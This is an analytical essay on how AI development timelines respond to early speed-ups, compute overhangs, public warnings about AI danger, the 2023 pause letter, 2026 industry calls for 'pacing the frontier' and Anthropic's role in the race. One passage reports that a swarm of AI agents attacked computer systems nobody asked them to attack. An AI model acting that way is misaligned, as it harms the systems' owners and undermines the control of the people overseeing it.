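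If Anna and Ben are deciding together, they should look at what the pair would change, which is 12 months in either case. Parfit once argued that overdetermined harms force each person to consider what the group does together. He withdrew this in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), and argued that each person should ask what their own act can be expected to change, given what others will do. That is sensible advice for someone who can't influence the others, but it is less helpful to a movement or professional body deciding whether its members should work at frontier labs, because its choice covers all of them.

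### Assigning blame

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's act became decisive. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Anna and Ben each have a responsibility of 1 for the early milestone if both were necessary, and 1/2 if either alone was sufficient. Unlike the Shapley value, this measure differs between the two cases, and the shares need not add up to a fixed total. Blame, unlike credit, also depends on what people knew.

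Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the responsibility they should have expected to bear, given what they believed or ought to have believed. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets is fully responsible for the death and the other nine aren't responsible at all, yet each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

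An approach that bases blame on beliefs can assign too little blame to everyone. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) describe a lake with a hundred fishermen, where all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish, so he does too, and each is right that holding back would not have saved any fish. Judged individually, they are almost blameless. A lab that builds dangerous AI because it is sure its rivals will do so anyway can make the same defence, and Altman came close to making it in his first email to Musk about OpenAI.

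Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start by assigning blame to the group, based on how much its members could have lowered the chance of the outcome by coordinating. They reduce that blame according to how burdensome coordination would have been, then divide it among the members by the Shapley value. Suppose two labs could have prevented a harmful release only by agreeing to, and the burden of reaching an agreement reduces their joint blame from 1 to 0.8. Each lab gets 0.4. If no agreement was possible, perhaps because neither lab could have checked whether the other was complying, both get close to zero. A lab's blame would then depend largely on whether the labs could have made a deal, which the argument that "somebody else would have built it" leaves out.

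### Explaining history

Christiano objected to the way Habryka assigned credit for AI investment. He listed other things that had affected it, such as the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders and the surprising success of transformers. He wrote that together they should account for all of the variance in investment, not a thousand times as much, as Habryka's method seemed to imply.

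He later corrected himself in Habryka's favour. Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its expected value, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far the quantity typically strays. When causes are independent, their variances add up, but the sizes of their effects don't. Suppose a hundred independent events each raise or lower AI investment by $10 billion, with equal chances. In billions of dollars, the standard deviation of the total is

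√(100 × 10²) = √10,000 = 100

The hundred effects add up to $1,000 billion if we ignore their direction, but most of the rises and falls cancel, so investment typically differs from expectations by only $100 billion. If 55 of the events raise investment and 45 lower it, investment ends up $100 billion above expectations, but someone who lists only the 55 that raised it will count $550 billion. Histories of AI acceleration are prone to this error because money drawn in by a launch is easier to notice than money that never came because a product flopped.

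The correction makes Habryka's figure look much less extreme. He had put ChatGPT's $10 billion at 8 to 20 per cent of the variation in investment due to products. If that variation is a standard deviation, ChatGPT accounts for the square of those shares, or about 0.6 to 4 per cent of the variance. The variance could then include at least 25 independent events of the same size. Habryka admitted that he had also been thinking about the mathematics slightly wrongly.

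Christiano's original worry still has some force, because the events on his list weren't independent. Microsoft could not have invested in OpenAI if OpenAI had not existed, and if transformers had worked badly, nearly everything else on the list would have mattered less. Even a modest correlation makes a large difference. If every pair of the hundred events had a correlation of 0.1, effects of $10 billion each would give a standard deviation of about $330 billion. Each effect would have to be only about $3 billion to bring the standard deviation back to $100 billion.

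A historian can therefore use variance to study why investment in 2023 differed from what people expected, or to check whether a long list of claimed effects is plausible. But variance can't identify everything that investment depended on. If chips had improved exactly as everyone predicted, they would explain none of the variance, even though there would have been no ChatGPT to invest in without better chips.

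## Can an early speed-up be cancelled by what happens later?

Chips kept improving through the 2010s whether or not anyone trained large language models on them. A lab that starts later can therefore buy more computing power for the same money, and it can use what others have learned in the meantime. This unused room for fast progress, which builds up while development is held back, is called an overhang. If late starters catch up completely, an early start brings some milestones forward without changing the date of AGI.

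### How an overhang builds up

Suppose no lab trains a model larger than today's for three years. Chip makers keep selling better chips to other customers, people keep producing text that could be used as training data, and researchers keep finding better methods by experimenting on small models. Each year, the gap grows between the largest model a lab could build and the largest one that exists. When the three years end, labs can close that gap much faster than chips and ideas normally improve.

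According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the World Wide Web similarly went from an obscure technical standard to a household name very quickly because homes and offices already had computers, many with modems.

Christiano used the argument to defend his work on RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He also applied it to spending. If companies are used to $1 billion training runs when transformative AI comes within reach, they could still quickly spend ten times more, so he would much rather the decisive runs cost $10 billion. He expected such effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of the slowdown from avoiding RLHF.

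This is a claim about benefits, and it could be true even if avoiding RLHF would have delayed AGI. Christiano believed that researchers would do most of the useful safety work once they had systems close to the dangerous ones. If he was right, a delay that lengthened the early years and shortened the last ones would be worth little.

According to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, some people worried about AI argued over the past decade that advancing it as quickly as possible might be good. They reasoned that the smartest AIs would then always need most of the world's computing power, so no breakthrough could suddenly allow thousands of them to run. The page calls this suicidal because a solution to alignment is too far away.

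### Two paths that cross

In principle, a late start can do more than catch up. Imagine two worlds that spend the same amount on AI training in 2020. In the early world, spending triples every year. In the late world, it stays flat until 2023 and then grows fivefold a year. After t years, spending has grown by a factor of 3^t in the early world and 5^(t−3) in the late one. The two are equal when

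t = 3 ln 5 / (ln 5 − ln 3) ≈ 9.5

so the paths meet in the middle of 2029, at about 32,000 times the starting level.

| Spending a milestone needs (2020 = 1) | Early world | Late world | Acceleration from starting early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2024.2 | 2025.9 | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 | 2026.3 | 2027.3 | 1.0 years |
| 32,000 | 2029.4 | 2029.4 | none |
| 1,000,000 | 2032.6 | 2031.6 | −1.0 years |

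The early world begins with a three-year lead and loses eight months of it for every tenfold increase in the spending the milestone requires. It therefore reaches AGI first if AGI needs 1,000 times the 2020 spending, but not if it needs a million times. Someone comparing the two worlds in 2026 would see the early one spending nearly six times as much and would naturally conclude that it would reach AGI first, even if the higher requirement were the true one.

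The last row assumes that the late world keeps growing fivefold a year after it catches up, which an overhang can't explain. Accumulated chips and ideas let the late world grow faster while it is behind, but once it has caught up, the early world has the same chips and ideas. If the late world's growth then drops to threefold a year, the paths merge and the early start causes no delay. An early start can delay AGI only if it leads to something that the late world avoids, such as strict regulation or tighter limits on chips.

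### Manheim's history without a safety movement

The risk researcher David Manheim has imagined in detail a world where AI arrives late. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Work on machine translation still produces the transformer, but nobody talks about general intelligence or tries to make models as big as possible. Cloud companies sell crude language models as dull office software, and people begin to notice them in 2025.

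Then hobbyists discover that much larger models trained on far more data work better, and the big companies quietly copy them. Hardware has improved so much by then that training a model as big as GPT-4 costs millions of dollars instead of a hundred million or more. By the start of 2027, companies are spending billions on training with 2027 chips and immediately using the results internally. Progress starts years later than it did in reality and ends more abruptly, with very little work done on safety.

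Manheim plainly says that this is a story, not evidence. He tells it because the usual assumption, that a world without the safety movement would simply have more time, is equally fictional. That is a fair point, but his scenario of later AI development also depends on luck. In it, ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other firms during the pandemic, so chip production can expand quickly when demand arrives. Without those licences, companies might have had the money and the idea in 2027 but still waited years for the chips.

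### How much would a late starter catch up?

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. In one, labs return to an underlying curve of progress as soon as a pause ends, so the pause has no lasting effect on when later advances arrive. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything afterwards by two years. The essay places the truth between these extremes but does not specify where.

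The main objection to full catch-up is that chips, talent and ideas don't accumulate by themselves. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay, argues that a pause would reduce investment in chip research and factories, in AI research and in the tools for large training runs, and that fewer people would enter the field. By the same reasoning, if ChatGPT's success persuaded chip makers to build more factories, a world without ChatGPT would have had less computing power available to whoever discovered chatbots later.

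AI Impacts adds several ways in which AI progress leads to more progress. AI products bring in revenue for the next model, their users generate data, and AI tools speed up research. Labs also learn by doing, so a training run goes better if the lab did one a tenth the size a year earlier. Frightening abilities may have the opposite effect by leading governments or companies to hold AI back, but AI Impacts thinks the feedback speeds up progress on balance.

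A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* replied that a three-year pause would end in a huge jump. Chips would become 64 times better, algorithms would improve by at least as much again, and companies would spend eight times more. The largest training run would then be 64 × 64 × 8, or about 32,000, times bigger in effect. (That this matches the crossing point of the two imaginary worlds is a coincidence.)

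The ordinary trend is a useful check on that number. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better algorithms make computing power go about 3.5 times further each year, and cites a finding that the computing power used in training has grown four to five times a year. Without any pause, these two trends together would multiply effective computing power by roughly 3,000 to 5,000 over three years. A pause seems unlikely to leave labs with more than that, so the commenter's figure is probably several times too high. Still, even a 3,000-fold increase would be alarming if it came all at once.

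How much overhang a slowdown creates depends largely on what it holds back. Another commenter thought that capping only the largest training runs would leave about 90 per cent of the overhang problem, because companies would keep buying chips to run existing models and researchers would keep improving algorithms. By contrast, AI Impacts says that making computing power more expensive, or slowing the spread of ideas, clearly doesn't create an overhang. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, part of the debate over the 2026 slowdown proposals, still listed as an open question whether a stockpile of chips would be dangerous after a slowdown.

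A single late starter can catch up more easily than a whole industry can. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A newcomer with enough money could have outbid other users for some of the rest. But if many AI chips exist because the leading labs succeeded, a world without any of those labs would have had far fewer chips to bid for.

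Adding computing capacity takes years. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI estimates about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory and four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion data centre. The late world in the example has to grow tenfold every 17 months for more than six years, so it would face these delays repeatedly.

History offers little evidence about how complete a catch-up would be. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds none. This counts somewhat against the argument, but few technologies have had steadily improving inputs, been stopped from outside and then been released, so there were few chances to see an overhang.

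### Models of delayed computing power

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) quantifies the catch-up by modelling the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outdoes top experts at virtually every mental task. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles each year even without the help researchers get from better AI.

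If a lab pauses for a year at the start while its stock of chips keeps growing, it resumes with four times the computing power and does research twice as fast. For a pause of d months and a milestone that was originally T months away, the delay that remains at the milestone is

delay = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(d/12) − 1) / 2^(T/12)] months

With d = 12 and T = 18, the remaining delay is 5.2 months, so the lab makes up more than half of the lost year. For a milestone three years away, only two months of delay would remain. But the delay never falls to zero, so in this model later catch-up can shrink an early speed-up but can't reverse it.

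Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the lab does, which critics of the overhang argument dispute. Changing that assumption in the same equations changes the result substantially.

| Growth in computing power during a 12-month pause | Delay left at the final milestone |
|---|---|
| Fourfold, as Gan assumes | 5.2 months |
| Twofold | 8.4 months |
| None | 12 months |

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan considers two countries that agree to pause together, one of them six months behind. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level. After two years of accumulating chips, it would need only 5.74 months. These results illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. Several of the inputs are judgments from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and Gan chose others for illustration.

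Whitfill and colleagues study a slowdown with no rebound. They start from OpenAI's own spending projections, in which its computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. In their model, new algorithms come from experiments that need computing power, so halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of METR's time horizon. An AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them takes place in the slow period.

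The calendar dates may already be too late, since they extend a trend that ended in 2025 and METR has found faster growth since. The model also assumes that AI cannot speed up research without more chips. Adding human researchers changes the result only slightly. Halving the growth of computing power then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The main test of the theory used only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It gave weak evidence of diminishing returns to computing power, which would make the delays longer.

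If Whitfill and colleagues are roughly right, an early boom's lasting effect on growth matters far more than the head start. In a similar comparison in METR's paper on time horizons, halving AI's current time horizon would delay the one-month milestone by only 0.6 years, while doubling the time the horizon takes to double would delay it by 4.8 years. So if the excitement around OpenAI permanently raised investment in chips by even a modest amount, the resulting speed-up would be larger for more distant milestones, not smaller as in the crossing example.

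### Early weeks and late weeks

Even if later events exactly cancel an early speed-up and AGI arrives on the same date, people may still care how the time was distributed. In the footnote he added to his post, Christiano wrote that bringing a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week was not a major harm, since not much was happening each week in 2018 to reduce the risk. AI Impacts also expects time near the end to be more valuable, because researchers will then have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what they are facing. On this view, it is good to trade faster progress early on for slower progress near the end.

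Gan's model of an 18-month stretch shows why an earlier month can be worth more. A month of delay produces safety knowledge, which reduces all the danger still to come, but it also means another month of exposure to the current AI. The net saving is

value of a month = m × R − w

where m is the knowledge gained, R is the total danger ahead and w is the danger from the current system during that month. At the start, Gan's scenario has m = 0.086, R = 1.386 and w = 0.002, so a month is worth about 0.117. In terms of probability, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 72. The value falls as AI advances, and turns negative around month 16, when the current system is already dangerous and little of the danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

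A later pause can still be better in Gan's model. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applies by then, the best time to begin a year-long pause moves from the start to just after month nine. If only one of those changes happens, the best time to begin is still within about two months of the start.

In these terms, Christiano thinks m was tiny in 2018, because few people were working on safety and the models they had were too weak for them to learn much from. Someone who expects alignment to come from mathematical theory, which doesn't need powerful models, would estimate a higher m for those years and regret the lost weeks more.

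## Does publicity about AI's dangers speed AI up or slow it down?

A product, ChatGPT, caused the "wakeup" that Christiano wrote about. People who warn about AI hope to cause a different kind, but they can't choose who hears them. A warning that machines may soon outwit everybody might make a senator want to restrict them and an investor want to buy shares.

### Two loops

Warnings can speed AI up by advertising it. Anyone who argues that a technology could end humanity is also arguing that it will be extraordinarily powerful. Engineers, investors and governments may then want it, or at least not want somebody else to get it first, as Altman and Musk felt about Google in 2015. Warnings can also slow AI down if they lead legislators to pass rules, residents to oppose data centres or companies to hold back. Each more capable model gives people more to worry about, so progress also leads to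 more warnings. Both effects are therefore feedback loops, the first amplifying progress and the second restraining it.

A simple formula combines them:

g = g₀ + (a − b)W

Here *g* is the growth rate of AI (its ability, or the money spent on it), *g₀* is the rate without warnings, and *W* is the volume of warnings. Each unit of warning adds *a* to the growth rate by attracting people and money, and subtracts *b* by provoking restraint.

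We can observe g but not g₀, because g₀ belongs to the baseline world. For example, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had grown 70 per cent a year since March 2023. That figure is equally consistent with warnings having sped spending up, slowed it down or had no effect.

| Growth without warnings (illustrative) | (a − b)W | Observed growth |
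|---|---|---|
| 60% | +10 points | 70% |
| 70% | 0 | 70% |
| 80% | −10 points | 70% |

Comparing years with many warnings to years with few doesn't solve the problem, because progress causes warnings. Suppose the volume of warnings is proportional to growth, so that W = kg. Then

g = g₀ / (1 − (a − b)k)

If (a − b)k is −0.2, warnings cut growth from 60 to 50 per cent in a slow year and from 90 to 75 per cent in a fast one. The fast year has 1.5 times as many warnings as the slow one. A chart would therefore show warnings and growth rising together, although warnings reduced growth in both years.

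Timing makes this harder still. An investor can react to a warning within weeks, but a law may take years. Suppose growth would be 50 points a year without warnings, on a logarithmic scale so that yearly growth adds up. A steady stream of warnings adds two points a year immediately and, after a lag of four years, starts to take away five. At the end of the fourth year the field is eight points ahead of where it would have been, a lead of about two months. It then loses three points a year. If L is the lag, the lead disappears at

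t = bL / (b − a) = (5 × 4) / (5 − 2) ≈ 6.7 years

A milestone reached in year four comes two months early, and one reached in year ten comes more than two months late. Someone who measured the effect of the warnings in year three would conclude that they speed AI up, and would be wrong about every milestone after year seven.

### The evidence for the accelerating loop

*The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* is the best-known argument that warnings about AI backfire. Toxoplasma is a parasite that passes back and forth between rodents and cats, and the essay proposes a similar relationship between AI progress and "AI doomerism", the belief that AI will very probably destroy us. Its author is confident of the individual facts but less sure that they add up to a useful way of seeing the world. The facts vary a good deal in strength as evidence.

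| Evidence in the essay | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Altman said Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI | Anecdotal | One interested person's opinion, with no estimate of timing |
| Engineers who hear about doom may decide to build AI | Plausible | The essay names no such engineer |
| Funders and executives may decide to pay for it | Documented for a few people | Warnings helped to interest Musk and Tallinn in AI, but nobody has counted the others |
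| Progress in AI makes warnings more relevant | Documented | The best-known open letter came about a week after GPT-4 |
| People who fear AI closely follow and discuss its progress | Plausible | They do, but it is unclear whether this speeds anything up |
| AI and warnings about it gain and lose status together | Anecdotal | The example is Yudkowsky, who got a TIME article and a TED talk only after major advances |
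| Ideas spread better when they have an adversary | Plausible | A general claim about ideas, with no case from AI |

The best-documented link is that AI progress leads to warnings, which would be true whether warnings speed AI up or slow it down. The evidence that warnings lead to progress is limited to a handful of founders and investors. They may have mattered a great deal, but they all made their decisions before 2016.

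Several people who commented on the essay thought the loop had been real but had since weakened. One believed that OpenAI had sped AI up, but asked whether anything else had happened on that scale. Another argued that people now pursue AI for profit, power and status, and don't need warnings of doom to interest them. If so, a has shrunk. In 2010 an investor could learn something from a warning about superhuman AI that few other investors had considered, but by 2026 they had all heard it. Meanwhile b has probably grown, since legislators had little reason in 2010 to regulate something that didn't exist. Warnings could therefore have sped AI up in Yudkowsky's early years and slowed it down more recently.

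Another commenter asked what people who are afraid of AI are supposed to do instead. They could play down its abilities to discourage investors, but that would be "such a transparent lie" that nobody would believe it for long. The commenter concluded that if warnings attract builders faster than they provoke a crackdown, the problem was never solvable. This goes too far, because people who warn about AI can choose their audience to some extent. A private briefing for a regulator should attract far fewer builders than a bestselling book.

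### Are the warnings marketing?

A more cynical theory is that AI companies warn about their products because the warnings help their business. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) sorts these accusations into three kinds in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Some critics think the companies are boasting, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also seem capable of office work. Others think they want to distract people from present harms, such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular accusation is that big companies seek regulatory capture by persuading the government that only they can be trusted with AI.

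Versions of these arguments appeared in the press in September 2026, after the leading labs had called for slower development. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that a race costing billions may not be the best sales pitch. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation but warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

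Alexander replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also points to people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. The heads of the companies also had the same fears before they ran them. Dario Amodei took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky about the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry.

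This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear. It is weaker evidence about how they use it, because a chief executive can sincerely believe something and still choose to say it when it helps the business. A sincere warning can also be wrong. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the people in the labs believe what they say and that it isn't just marketing hype, but sees no reason for the rest of us to believe them.

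A warning about AI can speed AI up or slow it down, whether or not the warning is sincere or true. A cynical warning would slow AI down if legislators took it seriously enough to pass a strict law, and a sincere one would speed AI up if it mainly impressed investors. Motive is only weak evidence of the effect. A company that used warnings as advertising would presumably expect them to increase sales more than they invited regulation, but it could easily misjudge how regulators would respond.

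Even successful regulatory capture might delay AI. Matthew Petti argued in Reason magazine in September 2026 that fear of superintelligence was leading would-be regulators to put AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly" and to ban uncontrolled research. He thinks this would make AI less safe. But with fewer independent labs searching, each new idea would take longer to find on average. The monopoly's profits would rise, and progress would probably slow unless the surviving labs compensated by pooling their computers.

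### The 2023 pause letter

The most famous warning of the ChatGPT era is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, while other AI research could continue.

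The labs did not pause. Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, complained a year later in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that "if anything they have sped up". Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) described the pause as "more like a firing gun". Both were right about the order of events, but the letter did not start the race, because the labs were already racing.

The spending figures can't separate the letter's effect from that of the products released just before it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than four months before the letter and GPT-4 eight days before it. Companies report their capital spending by the quarter, which is too coarse to distinguish events eight days apart. John Dinsdale, an analyst who tracks data centres, told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch.

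Records of training runs are a little more informative. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, took about 5.0 × 10²⁵, so at least one company went well past the limit within nine months. Elon Musk signed the letter, then launched his own lab, xAI, in July 2023. Training its Grok-3 later took about 22 times as much computation as training GPT-4. OpenAI did hold off for a while, but this can't have been a response to the letter. When Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, he was correcting an early draft of the letter, which had claimed that it was.

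Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. The trend shows no obvious break, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely, but a modest one could easily go unnoticed. If every lab had lost six months, the biggest models at any later date would have used about 2.2 (√5) times less computing power. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's computing power from its test scores, and those estimates are also off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an effect of a few weeks would be too small to detect.

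It is easier to argue that the letter influenced law, though that influence is no easier to measure. Six months later, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed it, complained that "no new laws have passed" (Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023)). By the letter's first anniversary, President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act. But the European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, and ChatGPT would have drawn legislators' attention to AI without any letter. None of the three measures required a lab to train its models more slowly, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

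Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, and blamed a "race to the bottom" between them. Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, said he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. By that standard it worked very well. But success is easy to claim when people describe their aim only afterwards, and making the public more worried about AI has not necessarily delayed its development.

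### Autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon said in an interview, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

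Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference mainly to timing, since by 2026 much of the public was already angry about data centres. He also mentions the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory that a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claim. It does suggest that a warning's effect depends heavily on what its audience is already upset about, and therefore that b is not fixed.

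Four days after Coxon's resignation became news, the four biggest labs all endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* presented the calls as following from the resignation. The timing fits, but the idea was already in circulation. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In August, before Coxon resigned, the columnist M.G. Siegler wrote that the frontier already seemed "sort of paused" and mentioned a White House plan to vet new models before release (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*).

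In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave different reasons for changing his position. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His account doesn't rule out Coxon's influence, since a chief executive would be unlikely to write that a former employee's viral post had forced him to act. Coxon may well have had more effect on the week in which the labs spoke than on whether they spoke.

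It is also unclear how much the labs slowed down. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) that the companies had paused some evaluations to add more monitoring, but evaluations are separate from training runs. Nobody outside the labs keeps a public count of training runs in progress. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that in early December a speed limit on self-improving AI was still one of Amodei's proposed principles for legislation.

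Spending plans show no retreat. The figures for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 went up during the year:

| When | Expected capital spending in 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| February | about $650 billion | Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) |
| June | up to $725 billion | investingLive (2026), from Goldman Sachs |
| October | up to about $740 billion | Fortune, adding up the four companies' plans |

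This is a poor test of the September calls, because companies had committed most of the year's money long before. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has the same problem. It put Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter and found that shipments of Google's AI chips, measured by computing power, had doubled since the second quarter. But the third quarter ended 18 days after the labs' announcements. If the labs meant what they said, the effect should show up in orders for 2027 and 2028.

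Governments also responded, in different ways. On 4 October President Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. Three weeks earlier Trump had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. The task force could recommend limits on AI or a national effort to build it before China does, and one viral warning could have contributed to either. The warning has not yet had a measured effect on law, spending or training. China dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic", and a government that believes this has no reason to slow its own companies down.

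Warnings can also provoke a campaign against caution. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of attacks that followed Coxon's resignation and targeted people who warn about AI. He argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting it, and says their arguments had won over several politicians and even the White House. If the campaign prevents a law that would otherwise have passed, its effect belongs in a, even though it attracts no engineers or investors. Johnston works to expose the industry's influence, so he may overstate how organised the backlash was.

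The industry's clearest defeat came on 3 November, when American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire. The votes could slow AI by limiting computing power, but publicity about AI's dangers may not have caused them. Capital B reported that opponents talked mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and they had been winning before Coxon was publicly known. Lichtenberg cites polling that shows public opinion turning in February and March 2026. In the first quarter of that year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion.

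That is equal to a fifth of what the four biggest spenders planned in February to invest during the year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a project's cost is spread over several years and a developer who loses in one county can often build in another. Still, it is the largest measured obstacle to AI in any of these episodes, and warnings about extinction did little to cause it. Coxon may have brought some voters to the polls in November, but no published count separates them from people who were worried about their bills.

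If the 2023 letter slowed AI down at all, it may have done so only now, by making it possible for the head of a frontier lab to propose a slowdown. Amodei refers to the letter in his essay, but says that a pause made little sense at the time because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By his account, he changed his mind because of the models, and would have reached the same view in 2026 without the letter.

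## Did Anthropic speed up the race it was founded to make safer?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic has more influence on other labs' safety practices when it leads them, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Chief executives rarely volunteer such admissions, so this one is better evidence than the same remark from a critic. But Amodei didn't estimate how much being ahead speeds up the field, and he thinks the company's record vindicates its strategy.

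Shaya Zarkesh disagrees. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and resigned in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), also without giving numbers, accused the company of having "significantly accelerated the AI race" by pushing the frontier itself, helping Chinese developers through distillation, and pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

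### From the front of the pack to the lead

Anthropic's founders argued that people who worry about AI need access to the most capable models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives two main reasons. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. The company recognised that building such models might speed up the technology it feared. It said it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

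Amodei's second argument is what he calls the "race to the top". If a careful company succeeds, he argues, its rivals will copy its safety methods and match its standards to avoid losing staff and customers. He says the founders believed this would make AI less dangerous than it would be without Anthropic. This counterfactual claim is about risk, so it could be true even if Anthropic brought AGI forward.

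According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think that pushing towards recursive self-improvement was desirable.

Other accounts support much of this. In an online discussion of the company's 2023 essay, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter said an employee had recently explained that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the actual front, to avoid accelerating the race. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and Gwern Branwen, who had talked to Amodei in October 2022, both came away believing that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but let others release theirs first. Some employees later said this had been a priority at the time, not a commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which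 it presented as an advance on the frontier. By September 2026 the company was "currently winning that AI race", in the words of Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

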